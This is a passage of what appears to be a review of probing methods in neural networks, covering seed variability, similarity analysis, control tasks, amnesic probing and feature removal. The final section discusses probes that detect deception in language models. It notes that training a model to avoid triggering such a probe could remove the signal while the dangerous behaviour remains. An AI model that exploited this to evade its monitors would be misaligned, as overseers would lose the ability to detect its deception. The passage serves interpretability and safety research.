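|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.3 | 100.0 | 42.7 | 100.0 |
| Concept bottleneck | 7.4 | 99.9 | 20.6 | 100.0 |
| With weak penalty | 0.0 | 92.7 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| With medium penalty | 0.0 | 46.0 | 0.0 | 32.2 |
| With strong penalty | 0.0 | 24.9 | 0.0 | 30.1 |

On Shapes3D, the weak penalty removed all measurable information about orientation without reducing accuracy, so the network did not need orientation in this layer to classify shapes. Stronger penalties did reduce accuracy, which Almudévar and colleagues attribute to the loss of information that helps with the task but is not part of the concepts. Shape was not one of the concepts, so a layer that encodes only the concepts provides little basis for classifying it.

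The penalty may not be the only cause of the removal, because the penalised networks also added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to their representations, while the ordinary concept bottleneck networks did not. Noise can hide a weak signal that a probe would otherwise detect. Training both kinds of network with the same noise would show how much the penalty itself removes.

### The training choices compared

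| Training choice | Effect on irrelevant features | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller starting weights | Reduce their share of the learned similarity; they may stay readable | Moderate: experiments show compression, but of features that are relevant in another context |
| Losses that separate classes more | Leave less room for them near the output | Strong for worse transfer to new tasks; indirect for irrelevant features |
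| Label smoothing | Removes differences between images of a class from the scores | Moderate for the scores; weak for the rest of the hidden layer |
| Self-supervised training without recolouring | Rewards the network for encoding colour | Weak: a calculation with two neurons |
| Self-supervised training with recolouring | Rewards the network for ignoring colour | Weak: the same calculation |
| Learning a feature earlier | Probably makes it more prominent later | Strong for features the network must output; untested for irrelevant ones |
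| Training on a different task first | Can leave traces in the weights that hidden activity does not show | Limited: simulations of simple recurrent networks |
| Penalty on extra information | Can remove them from the penalised layer | Good on two image collections, though added noise may contribute |

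## What stays the same when the experiment is repeated

Two networks with the same architecture, training images and accuracy can encode different irrelevant features. Training starts from random weights and usually presents the images in random order. A random seed, the number that starts a computer's random number generator, determines both. A result from one trained network may therefore hold only for that seed.

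Hermann and Lampinen illustrate this with two networks, each with two hidden neurons, that compute the exclusive-or of two inputs. In the AND–OR network, one neuron is 1 if both inputs are 1, and the other is 1 if at least one input is. In the single-input network, each neuron is 1 only if its own input is 1 and the other input is 0.

| Inputs | Label | AND–OR network | Single-input network |
|---|---|---|---|
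| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Both networks always give the correct label, the AND–OR network by subtracting AND from OR and the single-input network by adding the outputs of its two neurons. Only the AND–OR network distinguishes 0, 0 from 1, 1, which share a label, so a probe for this distinction would score 100% on the AND–OR network and 50% on the single-input network. The scores would be reversed for a probe for 0, 1 versus 1, 0. Hermann and Lampinen also computed the distance between each pair of inputs in each network's hidden layer, and found a correlation of −0.8 between the two sets of distances. They expect a wide layer to contain neurons of both kinds, which would explain why larger networks usually have positively correlated distances.

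Starting weights can also affect how much colour information the hidden layer keeps. In the earlier example with one hidden weight and one output weight, the starting value of the output weight determined whether 95% or 44% of the hidden colour signal remained, although the final output did not depend on colour in either case. In a wide layer these differences partly average out, so only repeated training can show how much the seed matters.

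### Ten networks from ten seeds

Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues trained ten networks of each of three architectures, changing only the seed for the starting weights (*Individual differences among deep neural network models*, 2020). They tested all ten networks of an architecture on the same 1,000 photographs, 100 from each of ten categories. AlexNet needs larger images, so it had its own set of photographs from the same categories. For each layer, they measured the distance between its responses to every pair of photographs. Their measure, representational consistency, is the squared correlation between two networks' sets of distances, averaged over the 45 pairs that ten networks form.

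| Architecture | Training images | Consistency at its lowest layer |
|---|---|---|
| All-CNN-C | CIFAR-10 | 44% |
| All-CNN-7 | CIFAR-10 | 71% |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 62% |

Accuracy hardly varied, ranging from 84.4% to 85.9% among the All-CNN-C networks and from 77.6% to 78.95% among the All-CNN-7 networks. The first layers were also very similar, and consistency fell with depth. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* cites measurements from AlexNet in which consistency was above 95% in the third layer, reached its minimum in the first fully connected layer, and rose back to 84% in the layer before the output.

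Mehrer and colleagues also trained networks on entirely different photographs of the same categories. This reduced consistency between the networks about as much as changing the starting weights did. Consistency also fell during training as accuracy rose. Dropout made the networks more alike but did not remove the differences.

Most of the disagreement concerned individual photographs rather than categories. Averaging the activations for each category and comparing only the ten averages raised consistency in the last layer of All-CNN-C to 88%, from 44% for individual photographs. Averages over random groups of photographs were less consistent than averages over real categories, so averaging alone does not explain the increase.

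This matters for irrelevant features because a feature that is independent of the label varies within each class. The labels constrain where a network places airplanes as a group much more than where it places one airplane relative to another. The background colour of an airplane photograph could therefore affect the distances more in one network than in another. But Mehrer and colleagues did not probe for colour or any other named feature, and distances can change without changing what a probe can decode.

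### Easy features repeat better

Hermann and Lampinen compared their networks in a similar way, using five runs per condition and 10,000 Trifeature images, ten for each combination of shape, texture and colour. They reported the correlation between two networks' distances, not its square.

| Networks compared | Mean correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two trained on shape | 0.624 | 0.615 to 0.632 |
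| Two trained on texture | 0.408 | 0.394 to 0.420 |
| Two untrained | 0.619 | 0.542 to 0.702 |

Two shape networks share about 39% of the variance in their distances, and two texture networks about 17%, if we square the correlations. Texture was also the hardest feature to read from untrained networks. Similarly, when the inputs were lists of ones and zeros, networks that relied on the easy feature were much more alike than networks that had to learn the exclusive-or. This may be because networks can compute a hard feature in several quite different ways, as the two tiny networks above do.

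The runs may have differed in their training images rather than their starting weights, because Hermann and Lampinen fixed the starting weights across their vision experiments and trained on five different splits of the images. The gap between shape and texture would still be a real difference in repeatability, but the starting weights may not have caused it.

They also found that networks trained on one task resembled untrained networks more than they resembled networks trained on another task. The earlier layer with one shape neuron and one colour neuron shows how this can happen. Suppose both neurons take the values ±1 before training. Training on shape shrinks the colour neuron to ±0.5, and training on colour shrinks the shape neuron to ±0.5. By the alignment formula, each trained layer has an alignment of 0.86 with the untrained layer, but the two trained layers have an alignment of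 only 0.47 with each other because each task shrinks a different neuron.

A trained network can therefore have learned a great deal and still resemble an untrained one. This resemblance also makes it plausible that the trained network's irrelevant features are largely left over from its random initialization, although a single similarity score cannot show which features produce it.

### The same answers in the same order

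Networks trained from different seeds look far more alike in their outputs. In *Let's Agree to Agree*, Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020) trained 27 ResNet-50s on ImageNet, each with its own starting weights and order of images. After each stage of training, they counted how many of the networks classified each image correctly. For most images, either nearly all the networks were right or nearly all were wrong. If their errors had been independent, then at 60% accuracy about 60% of the networks would have classified a typical image correctly.

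As training continued, images moved from the second group to the first in much the same order for every network. To measure this order, the researchers scored each image by the proportion of networks that classified it correctly, averaged over the stages of training. The scores from two separate sets of 13 ResNet-50s had a correlation of 0.99. Between ResNet-50s and AlexNets the correlation was 0.87, although AlexNet makes almost twice as many errors.

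Both this study and that of Mehrer and colleagues included AlexNets trained on ImageNet, so differences in architecture or data do not easily explain their contrasting results. The results are compatible because networks can give identical answers and still differ in every direction of the last hidden layer that does not affect the class scores. They can also use different hidden neurons to compute the same scores, as the exclusive-or networks do.

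Hacohen and colleagues trained 100 small convolutional networks on artificial striped patches from 12 overlapping classes that differed in orientation and colour. The networks reached similar accuracy but, unlike networks trained on photographs, learned the images in different orders. Networks that memorised random labels also had no common order. Trifeature images are artificial too, so the agreement between networks trained on photographs may not carry over to the shape and colour experiment.

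The ImageNet networks' answers agreed less the more the test images differed from ImageNet, though still more than random answers would. Differences between seeds that don't show up on familiar images can therefore affect answers on unfamiliar ones.

### Drift from inputs the network ignores

A representation can also change if training continues after accuracy has stopped improving. Neuroscientists call this representational drift. *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (Pashakhanloo, 2025) shows that inputs irrelevant to the task can cause it.

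His simplest case is a one-layer network that learns, without labels, to represent the m directions in which its inputs vary most and to output zero for the rest. The input has n dimensions, so the network ignores n − m of them. Write each input as a relevant part x_rel plus an ignored part x_irr. Once the network has learned the task, one more input changes the weights W by

ΔW = η · (W x_rel) · x_irrᵀ

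where η is the learning rate. The change is zero if either part is missing. When both are present, the ignored part disturbs the weights that represent the relevant part. These disturbances cancel on average, but they keep the weights fluctuating around the solution, and the fluctuations slowly rotate the representation.

If the relevant directions have variance 1 and the ignored ones have a much smaller variance λ, the drift rate is approximately

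η³λ²(m − 1)(n − m) / 8

Doubling the variance of the ignored inputs makes the drift four times as fast, and doubling the learning rate makes it eight times as fast. More ignored dimensions also speed it up.

Pashakhanloo also analyses a two-layer linear network trained with target outputs and weight decay, which is closer to the shape network. Here the drift rate is proportional to

(k − 1) · [ k + 2 + (n − k)λ/2 ]

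where k is the number of input directions that the task needs. This network drifts even without irrelevant inputs, but they add to the rate. With three relevant directions and 50 ignored ones of variance 0.1, the bracket rises from 5 to 7.5, so the drift is 50% faster.

These derivations hold only for linear networks and small learning rates. The evidence for nonlinear networks is a simulation of a small network whose task was to output a position on a ring while receiving six irrelevant noisy inputs. The positions that the hidden neurons responded to changed gradually, and faster when the noise was stronger, but the similarity matrix stayed stable.

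The matrix can stay stable because rotation changes each neuron's activity without changing the distances between inputs. A new linear probe should then decode a feature as well as before, but a probe trained before the drift would use the wrong directions. A frozen network does not drift, so drift affects only comparisons between different stages of training. Pashakhanloo measured drift in the representation of relevant inputs and did not test whether irrelevant features became easier or harder to decode.

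The simulations also isolate the effect of data order. To measure drift, Pashakhanloo took one trained network and continued its training several times, each time with different random samples. The copies started with the same weights, so the later differences came only from the data.

### Similar matrices for different reasons

A high similarity score between two networks doesn't prove that they encode the same features. Suppose a layer in one network encodes only shape, a layer in the other encodes only colour, and the test images contain only red squares and blue circles. The two layers have identical similarity matrices, so their score is 1. Adding blue squares and red circles in equal numbers lowers the score to 0, although neither network has changed.

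*Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can happen in deep networks. Representational similarity analysis is the method of correlating distances that Mehrer and colleagues and Hermann and Lampinen used. The researchers trained one VGG-16 on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and others on photographs with one added pixel, whose location indicated the class. The networks trained with the pixel classified images perfectly when it was present and near chance when it was absent, so they had learned to use the pixel instead of the object.

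In one version, the researchers placed the pixels of two classes close together if the ordinary network represented those classes as similar. On images with the pixels, the pixel network was then about as similar to the ordinary network as two ordinary networks are to each other. The similarity was much lower when the pixel locations did not follow the ordinary network's distances between classes. It was also low for every pixel network on images without the pixels.

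This happens even when the two features differ, as long as objects close in one also tend to be close in the other. Photographs may often have this property, since cats and dogs resemble each other in shape, colour and texture more than either resembles a ship. A revised version, *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, argues that standard corrections may fail when nobody knows which features are confounded. The same four researchers presented the argument at a 2024 machine learning workshop as *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*. They inserted the pixels themselves, so the experiments show that such confounds can mislead, but not how often they do.

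A similarity score can also miss a feature. Hermann and Lampinen trained a network to report both the easy and the hard feature of their lists of ones and zeros, and its representations closely resembled those of a network that reported only the easy one. Comparisons across seeds therefore need test images that combine the features evenly, and a separate probe for each feature.

### A protocol for shape and colour

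Suppose a researcher wants to know whether learning seven shapes makes seven colours harder for a probe to read. The experiment needs three seeds. The data seed selects the training images and their order, the network seed sets the starting weights, and the probe seed selects the images that train the probe. For the main result, each network gets its own data seed and network seed. In additional runs, the researcher can fix one and vary the other to see which affects the result more. Several probes on one network are repeated measurements of that network, so the researcher should average them rather than count them as additional networks.

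The researcher also saves each network's starting weights and probes the network before training. Subtracting this baseline result from the result after training removes differences that were present at the start.

To measure the accuracy the probing procedure produces by chance, the researcher randomly reassigns the colour labels among the images and repeats the whole procedure, including any choice of the best probe settings. If the probe then averages 16% instead of 14.3%, the procedure inflates accuracy, and 16% is the fairer standard for chance.

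Testing on new combinations prevents the colour probe from succeeding by recognising "red square" as a unit. The probe can be trained on four shapes in all seven colours and tested on the other three shapes, also in all seven colours, which keeps colour and shape independent in both sets. This is better than leaving only red squares out of the probe's training set. In that case, even if the layer encodes only shape, the probe can learn that squares are never red, and it will then do worse than chance on red squares. The network itself should be trained on all 49 combinations, because leaving some out would make colour informative about shape.

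Finally, the interval around the result should reflect differences between networks. These invented accuracies, each measured on 1,000 test images, show why:

| Seed | Colour accuracy before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 61% | −31 |
| 2 | 97% | 74% | −23 |
| 3 | 88% | 49% | −39 |
| 4 | 95% | 70% | −25 |
| 5 | 90% | 56% | −34 |

The average change across the five networks is −30.4 points. Pooling all the test images and treating them as independent gives a 95% interval of about ±1.5 points. That interval reflects how precisely the experiment measured these five networks and leaves out variation between seeds. Treating each network's change as one data point gives ±8.1 points. Ignoring which baseline belongs to which network would widen the interval to about ±12 points.

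Training more networks narrows the interval, and small networks take little enough compute that a researcher can train many, as Alleman and colleagues did with 20 for each activation function. The researcher should also report every network's result, because an average can hide two kinds of solution. If half the seeds produced AND–OR networks and half produced single-input networks, a probe trained to distinguish 0, 0 from 1, 1 would average 75%, even though no network scored 75%.

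## What a successful readout does and does not show

Suppose a probe reads colour from a shape-trained network with 60% accuracy, against 14.3% for guessing. This shows that colour can be decoded from the network's activations. It takes further evidence to show that the network represents colour, or that it uses colour to name shapes.

Neither conclusion follows. The probe may have learned the labels largely by itself, or it may be reading another feature that correlates with colour in the test images. And even if the layer does encode colour, the network's output may not depend on it, as with the colour neuron whose output weight is zero. People often add a fourth step, that training taught the network to represent colour, but this doesn't follow if the network already encoded colour when its weights were random.

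### Control tasks

A probe with enough weights can learn labels that have little to do with what the network represents. Hewitt and Liang measured this for ELMo, a pretrained language model, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). The real task was to give each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever that word occurred. These tags follow no rule, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

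| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units scores 97.3% on the real tags, 0.1 points higher than the linear probe, but it can also memorise most of the random tags. Its score is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's. Dropout, the usual way of restraining such probes, did not reliably help.

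Control accuracy depends on the layer as well as the probe. A linear probe identified parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher in the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which helps a probe memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can account for success on random labels. Its method, which replaces the usual probe with a prompt, scored 74.48% on random tags. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it would have been the least selective method in the comparison, although another test in the paper had suggested the opposite.

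A control is most useful when it tests a specific rival explanation. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which hidden states from a language model's written-out reasoning will work when patched into another run. Earlier states work more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. The real probes score higher than this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

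*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. That is reasonable, but selectivity is calculated without using the network's output. The colour neuron with zero output weight could pass any control task without affecting the classification.

### Properties that the task does not need

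Ravichander and colleagues designed their training data to separate what a network encodes from what its task requires. Besides the past-tense sentences described earlier, they made one data set in which every subject was singular and another in which every object was singular. They trained four kinds of sentence model on each data set and compared them with models trained on the same number of ordinary sentence pairs.

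Probes detected the three properties with 72% to 83% accuracy in the models that could not use them, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was at most 2.7 percentage points higher in the ordinary models. The words that reveal each property did not overlap between the probe's training and test sentences, so the probes could not have succeeded by memorising those words. Accuracy was lower, between 61% and 71%, when the word vectors started out random, but the two groups of models still differed by no more than about 2 points.

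This is good evidence that a feature can be readable from a network without being needed for its task. It is weaker evidence that training added anything, because the comparison did not include untrained sentence models.

A second experiment let the property vary. Each example was a pair of strings made of the letters a and b, and the network had to report whether the two strings began with the same letter. The researchers then inserted the letter c after the first letter of some strings, and later probed for it. They used four rules for inserting c:

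- **Noise:** into a random half of the strings.
- **Uncorrelated:** into first strings that began with a.
- **Partial:** into any string that began with a.
- **Full:** into both strings whenever they began with the same letter.

A probe could detect c well above chance in all four cases. The noise condition matches the irrelevant features of the shape task, because c varied and had no connection to the answer. In the "uncorrelated" condition, c did not predict the answer by itself, but it could still help because it revealed the first letter of one of the two strings the network had to compare, so this condition does not match those features.

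Networks with smaller hidden layers solved the task equally well but encoded c less clearly. Larger probes did not consistently decode c better. This suggests that c remained decodable more because the network had spare capacity than because the probe was powerful.

### Removing a feature and watching the output

To find out whether a network uses a feature, one can remove it and see what happens. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property and removed the direction it used. For a representation h and a probe direction w, the result is

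h′ = h − [ (w·h) / (w·w) ] · w

The new vector has no component along w, so that probe no longer works. They trained another probe on the changed vectors, removed its directions too, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always choosing the most common value. They then passed the changed vectors to BERT's output layer, which predicts words.

This procedure could do damage simply by deleting so many directions, so the researchers deleted the same number of random directions as a control. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly, because in this test it could see the word it had to name.

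| Property | Always guess the most common | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4% | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 13.2% | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 31.8% | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 86.1% | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
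| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 58.5% | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could identify where a phrase starts with 85% accuracy, yet removing that information did not reduce BERT's accuracy. Removing coarse parts of speech lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 points, compared with 4 for removing random directions. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because removing them meant deleting 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, and deleting 738 at random does almost as much damage.

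Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between probe accuracy and a property's importance to the model's predictions. With only six properties, they could easily have missed a moderate correlation. Their phrase-boundary result alone is better evidence that a probe can decode a property that matters little to those predictions.

Even there, the conclusion is limited to one layer and one kind of input. When the researchers hid the word that BERT had to predict, removing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while random removal lowered it only to 57.3%. The researchers also point out that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer depend on them in the last one.

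### How a removal test can mislead

Removing an unused feature can make it look important. In the layer with one shape neuron and one colour neuron, the output depends only on shape. If 80% of the squares in the test data are red and 80% of the circles are blue, the shape neuron also predicts colour with 80% accuracy. The first probe finds the colour neuron, and the procedure deletes it. The next probe finds the shape neuron, and the procedure deletes that too. The network can then no longer classify shapes, although it never used colour.

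Elazar and colleagues check for this by giving the network the true value of the removed property and retraining the output layer. In the example, supplying the colour would restore accuracy on shape to only 80%, which would show that the procedure had removed something besides colour. In their own data, this step restored word accuracy to 92% or more for five of the properties, but to only 74% for grammatical relations.

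Removing a feature that the network uses can also make it look unimportant, because some of it survives. Suppose two neurons both respond to colour, and the gap between the average responses to red and blue is the same in each, but the noise in one has four times the variance of the noise in the other. The best linear probe gives the noisier neuron a quarter of the weight it gives the other. Removing the probe's direction then leaves 51% of the gap between the two averages, and later layers can still use it. Removing the direction that connects the two averages would close the gap completely.

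*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) proposes these two methods as more precise ways to remove a property than repeated probing. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction does not test whether a network needs a feature. After any removal, a researcher should at least train a new probe to check that the feature is gone.

Nonlinear traces of a feature are harder to rule out. Even when no linear probe can detect the feature, it can remain available to later layers because they are nonlinear. Removing a feature can also change the output by giving those layers activations unlike those in training. So neither a control task nor a removal test is enough to establish whether a network uses a feature. The two are more convincing together, particularly if setting the feature to a different realistic value also changes the output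 as predicted.

### Causal structure without training

Interventions inside a network can also reveal structure that training did not create. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) looks for groups of neurons that depend on one another. Its method changes the input to gradually switch off a group of neurons, and tests whether another neuron's activation changes too. If it does, the method records the neurons as a unit. Two neurons make an edge, three make a triangle, and larger groups make higher-dimensional shapes. Together, these shapes form a directed simplicial complex.

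Bleher applied it to tiny networks that report which quarter of the plane a point lies in. Networks he designed by hand produced complexes with at most 23 elements. Trained networks produced complexes with up to 365 elements, some reaching dimension four, but networks with random weights produced complexes of comparable size. For one of the two architectures, five of the twelve untrained complexes were larger than the trained network's complex for the same quarter. Bleher concludes that size and dimension do not show that a structure was learned. Causal measurements therefore need an untrained baseline, just as probes do.

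### Exclusive-or features

A probe may be able to read far more features from a network than are useful for the network's task. For example, one yes-or-no feature might be whether a statement begins with "Alice:" rather than "Bob:", and another whether it contains the word "not". If a layer encodes only these two features, their four combinations sit at the corners of a square, and their exclusive-or (true when exactly one of them is true) groups opposite corners together. No straight line separates the two pairs, so a linear probe can get at most three of the four corners right, or 75%.

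Linear probes did much better in informal experiments with the language model LLaMA-2-13B. The inputs were statements such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela", each preceded by one of the two names. Probes on the 14th layer recovered the exclusive-or of name and negation almost perfectly, although this combination has no obvious use for predicting text. Results were similar for other arbitrary pairs of features. The model must therefore represent something beyond the two features themselves.

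There are several possible explanations:

- **Chance.** Random nonlinear layers mix features, as the r² term in the formula for a random ReLU layer showed. But when the weights of LLaMA-2-13B were shuffled, probes no longer beat 75%. In small random networks, the exclusive-or became readable only when the input contained many copies of each feature. This fits the formula, because a pair of features that makes up little of the input contributes very little to the r² term.
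- **Interference.** The model may compute one feature slightly differently when the other is present, for instance because both compete for the same attention. A probe can detect a consistent difference of this kind.
- **Useful combinations.** The model may compute many other features that each correlate slightly with the exclusive-or, and a probe can add them up.
- **Usefulness of the exclusive-or itself.** Negation reverses whether a statement is true, so combining features with "not" could help. A model might also compute many combinations early and select the useful ones later.

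None of these explanations has been confirmed. The effect may also not be universal. In an early attempt with another model and product reviews, probes had over 90% accuracy on the separate features but only 75% on their exclusive-or, which is the most a linear probe can achieve from the two separate features alone.

Exclusive-or features matter because they can mislead a probe when the data change. Write two features as a and b, each +1 or −1. Their product ab is −1 when they differ, so it carries the same information as the exclusive-or. Let a layer encode a with strength 1 and ab with strength k, and train a probe to read a using only examples where b is −1. In these examples ab is always −a, so the probe finds two good signals and uses both. With equal noise in every direction, the best linear probe gives the score

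a − k²·ab = a(1 − k²b)

On the training data, the score is a(1 + k²), so the extra signal helps. When b changes to +1, the score becomes a(1 − k²), and the extra signal pushes it toward the wrong answer. The table gives the resulting accuracies for noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Strength k of the exclusive-or | Accuracy when b = −1, as in training | Accuracy when b = +1 |
|---|---|---|
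| 0 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 0.5 | 98.7% | 91.0% |
| 0.8 | 99.5% | 71.3% |
| 1 | 99.8% | 50.0% |

As k grows, the probe gets better on data where b is −1, as in its training data, and worse on data where b has its other value. Testing on held-out examples would not reveal the problem if b were −1 in those too. Training the probe on both values of b fixes it, but a researcher has to know which feature to vary, and 1,000 features form 499,500 possible pairs.

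In practice, linear probes often transfer to new data, so k is probably well below 1 in many cases. In LLaMA-2-13B, the name and the negation each lay along one of the three largest directions of variation, while their exclusive-or began to appear only around the sixth. A probe for whether a statement was true transferred well from "Alice" statements to "Bob" statements, but less well from plain statements to negated ones.

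### Removing unwanted features from classifiers

Removing a feature can also improve a classifier. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2023) uses photographs of land birds and water birds, most shown against the matching background. The background is a spurious feature, and a linear classifier trained on a pretrained network's output uses it. With a ResNet-50 as the pretrained network, the classifier was right on 83.1% of test images overall, but on only 60.2% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

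The researchers ranked the network's 2,048 neurons by how much they responded to the bird rather than the background, and kept the top 100. This raised accuracy in the worst group to 67.7%. Individual neurons mixed the two kinds of information, which limited how much deleting neurons could help. They then trained a linear map to split the representation into one part for the bird, one for the background and one for everything else. A classifier on the 20 largest directions of the bird part reached 81.7% in the worst group, close to the 82.9% of a classifier trained on balanced data.

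Deleting neurons did not help with DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, so networks differ in how neatly they separate two features. The experiment tested new classifiers on top of frozen representations, so it shows what those classifiers used but not what the original networks used for their own tasks.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, proposed a method called SHIFT, which needs no labels for the unwanted feature. It relies on sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. People can often interpret these directions by looking at the texts that activate them. For each direction, the researchers estimate how much the classifier's loss m would change if its activation a were set to zero:

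effect = m(x | a = 0) − m(x)

A person then inspects the directions with large effects, and the method deletes those the person judges irrelevant to the task. A feature judged irrelevant may well still correlate with the label.

The researchers tested SHIFT on short biographies, using two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The classifier had to tell professors from nurses, but all the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women. For Pythia, a person judged 55 of 67 directions irrelevant. The table shows percentages on balanced test data. "Gender" is how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, regardless of profession, and should be near 50.

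| Measure | Original classifier | Random directions deleted | SHIFT | SHIFT, then output layer retrained | Trained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia: profession | 61.9 | 61.8 | 88.5 | 93.1 | 93.0 |
| Pythia: gender | 87.4 | 87.5 | 54.0 | 52.0 | 49.4 |
| Pythia: worst group | 24.4 | 24.4 | 76.0 | 89.0 | 91.9 |
| Gemma: profession | 67.7 | 67.3 | 76.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Gemma: gender | 81.9 | 82.3 | 51.5 | 52.4 | 50.6 |
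| Gemma: worst group | 18.2 | 18.0 | 50.0 | 92.9 | 93.1 |

Deleting the gender directions changed the classifier's answers, but deleting random directions did not. This is evidence that the classifier used gender, which a probe alone could not have shown.

Later checks on Pythia suggest that the task was too easy to show much about the method. Ten of the 55 directions represent individual words before the model has processed them in context. Deleting only these ten gave 85.6% accuracy on profession and 72.3% in the worst group, which preserved most of the original gain. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and training an ordinary classifier on the model's first layer gave 93.7% and 89.2%, though accuracy with this approach was only 86.5% on the layer that Marks and colleagues used. SHIFT may still work on harder problems, but removing words like "she" does not require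 a sparse autoencoder. A better test would use a concept that can't be identified from a short list of words.

### Probes for safety-relevant concepts

Researchers want to tell whether a language model believes what it writes or is trying to deceive. A probe that accurately separates honest from deceptive examples may have found something the model encodes but does not act on. For instance, a model that reads a story about a liar may represent deception because the story is about it, even though the model's own answer is honest. A probe trained on short, simple examples may also rely on a combination of features whose meaning changes in longer conversations, as in the exclusive-or calculation.

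Searching a layer for whatever stands out can miss the features that matter. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann found that an easy feature can dominate a layer even when the network computes a hard one equally well. If deception is hard to compute, the directions that represent it may be faint, and simpler features of the text may hide them.

A researcher would have to change the concept's representation inside the model to show that the model acts on it, and compare the effect on behaviour with the effect of changing random directions. Most tests of such methods have used pairs of concepts such as gender and profession, or a review's sentiment and product category. Separating what a user wants from what merely looks good to the user is likely to be much harder, because the two coincide in most training examples.

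Probes remain useful even if the model does not use the information they detect. Ravichander and colleagues point out that a representation often serves as input to another system, in which case the information it contains matters, however it got there. In the overlearning experiments, for example, anyone with access to a network's hidden layer could learn a person's race from it, whether or not the network's task required that information. Probes also take less compute than causal tests and suggest directions for them.

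A failed probe can also be informative, and according to Ravichander and colleagues it can be more meaningful than a successful one. But a failed linear probe rules out only a linear code, and only in the layer and on the data tested. For linear probes, Elazar and colleagues therefore go too far when they claim that a model cannot use a property that a probe reads no better than chance. In Huang and Chang's vision transformer, a probe did poorly on tokens whose replacement could still change the answer.

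A probe can also serve as an alarm if it detects a signal that accompanies the dangerous behaviour in deployment, whether or not the signal causes that behaviour. But an alarm based on an unused feature is fragile. If developers trained the model to avoid triggering the alarm, gradient descent could remove the signal without hurting task performance or changing the dangerous behaviour.
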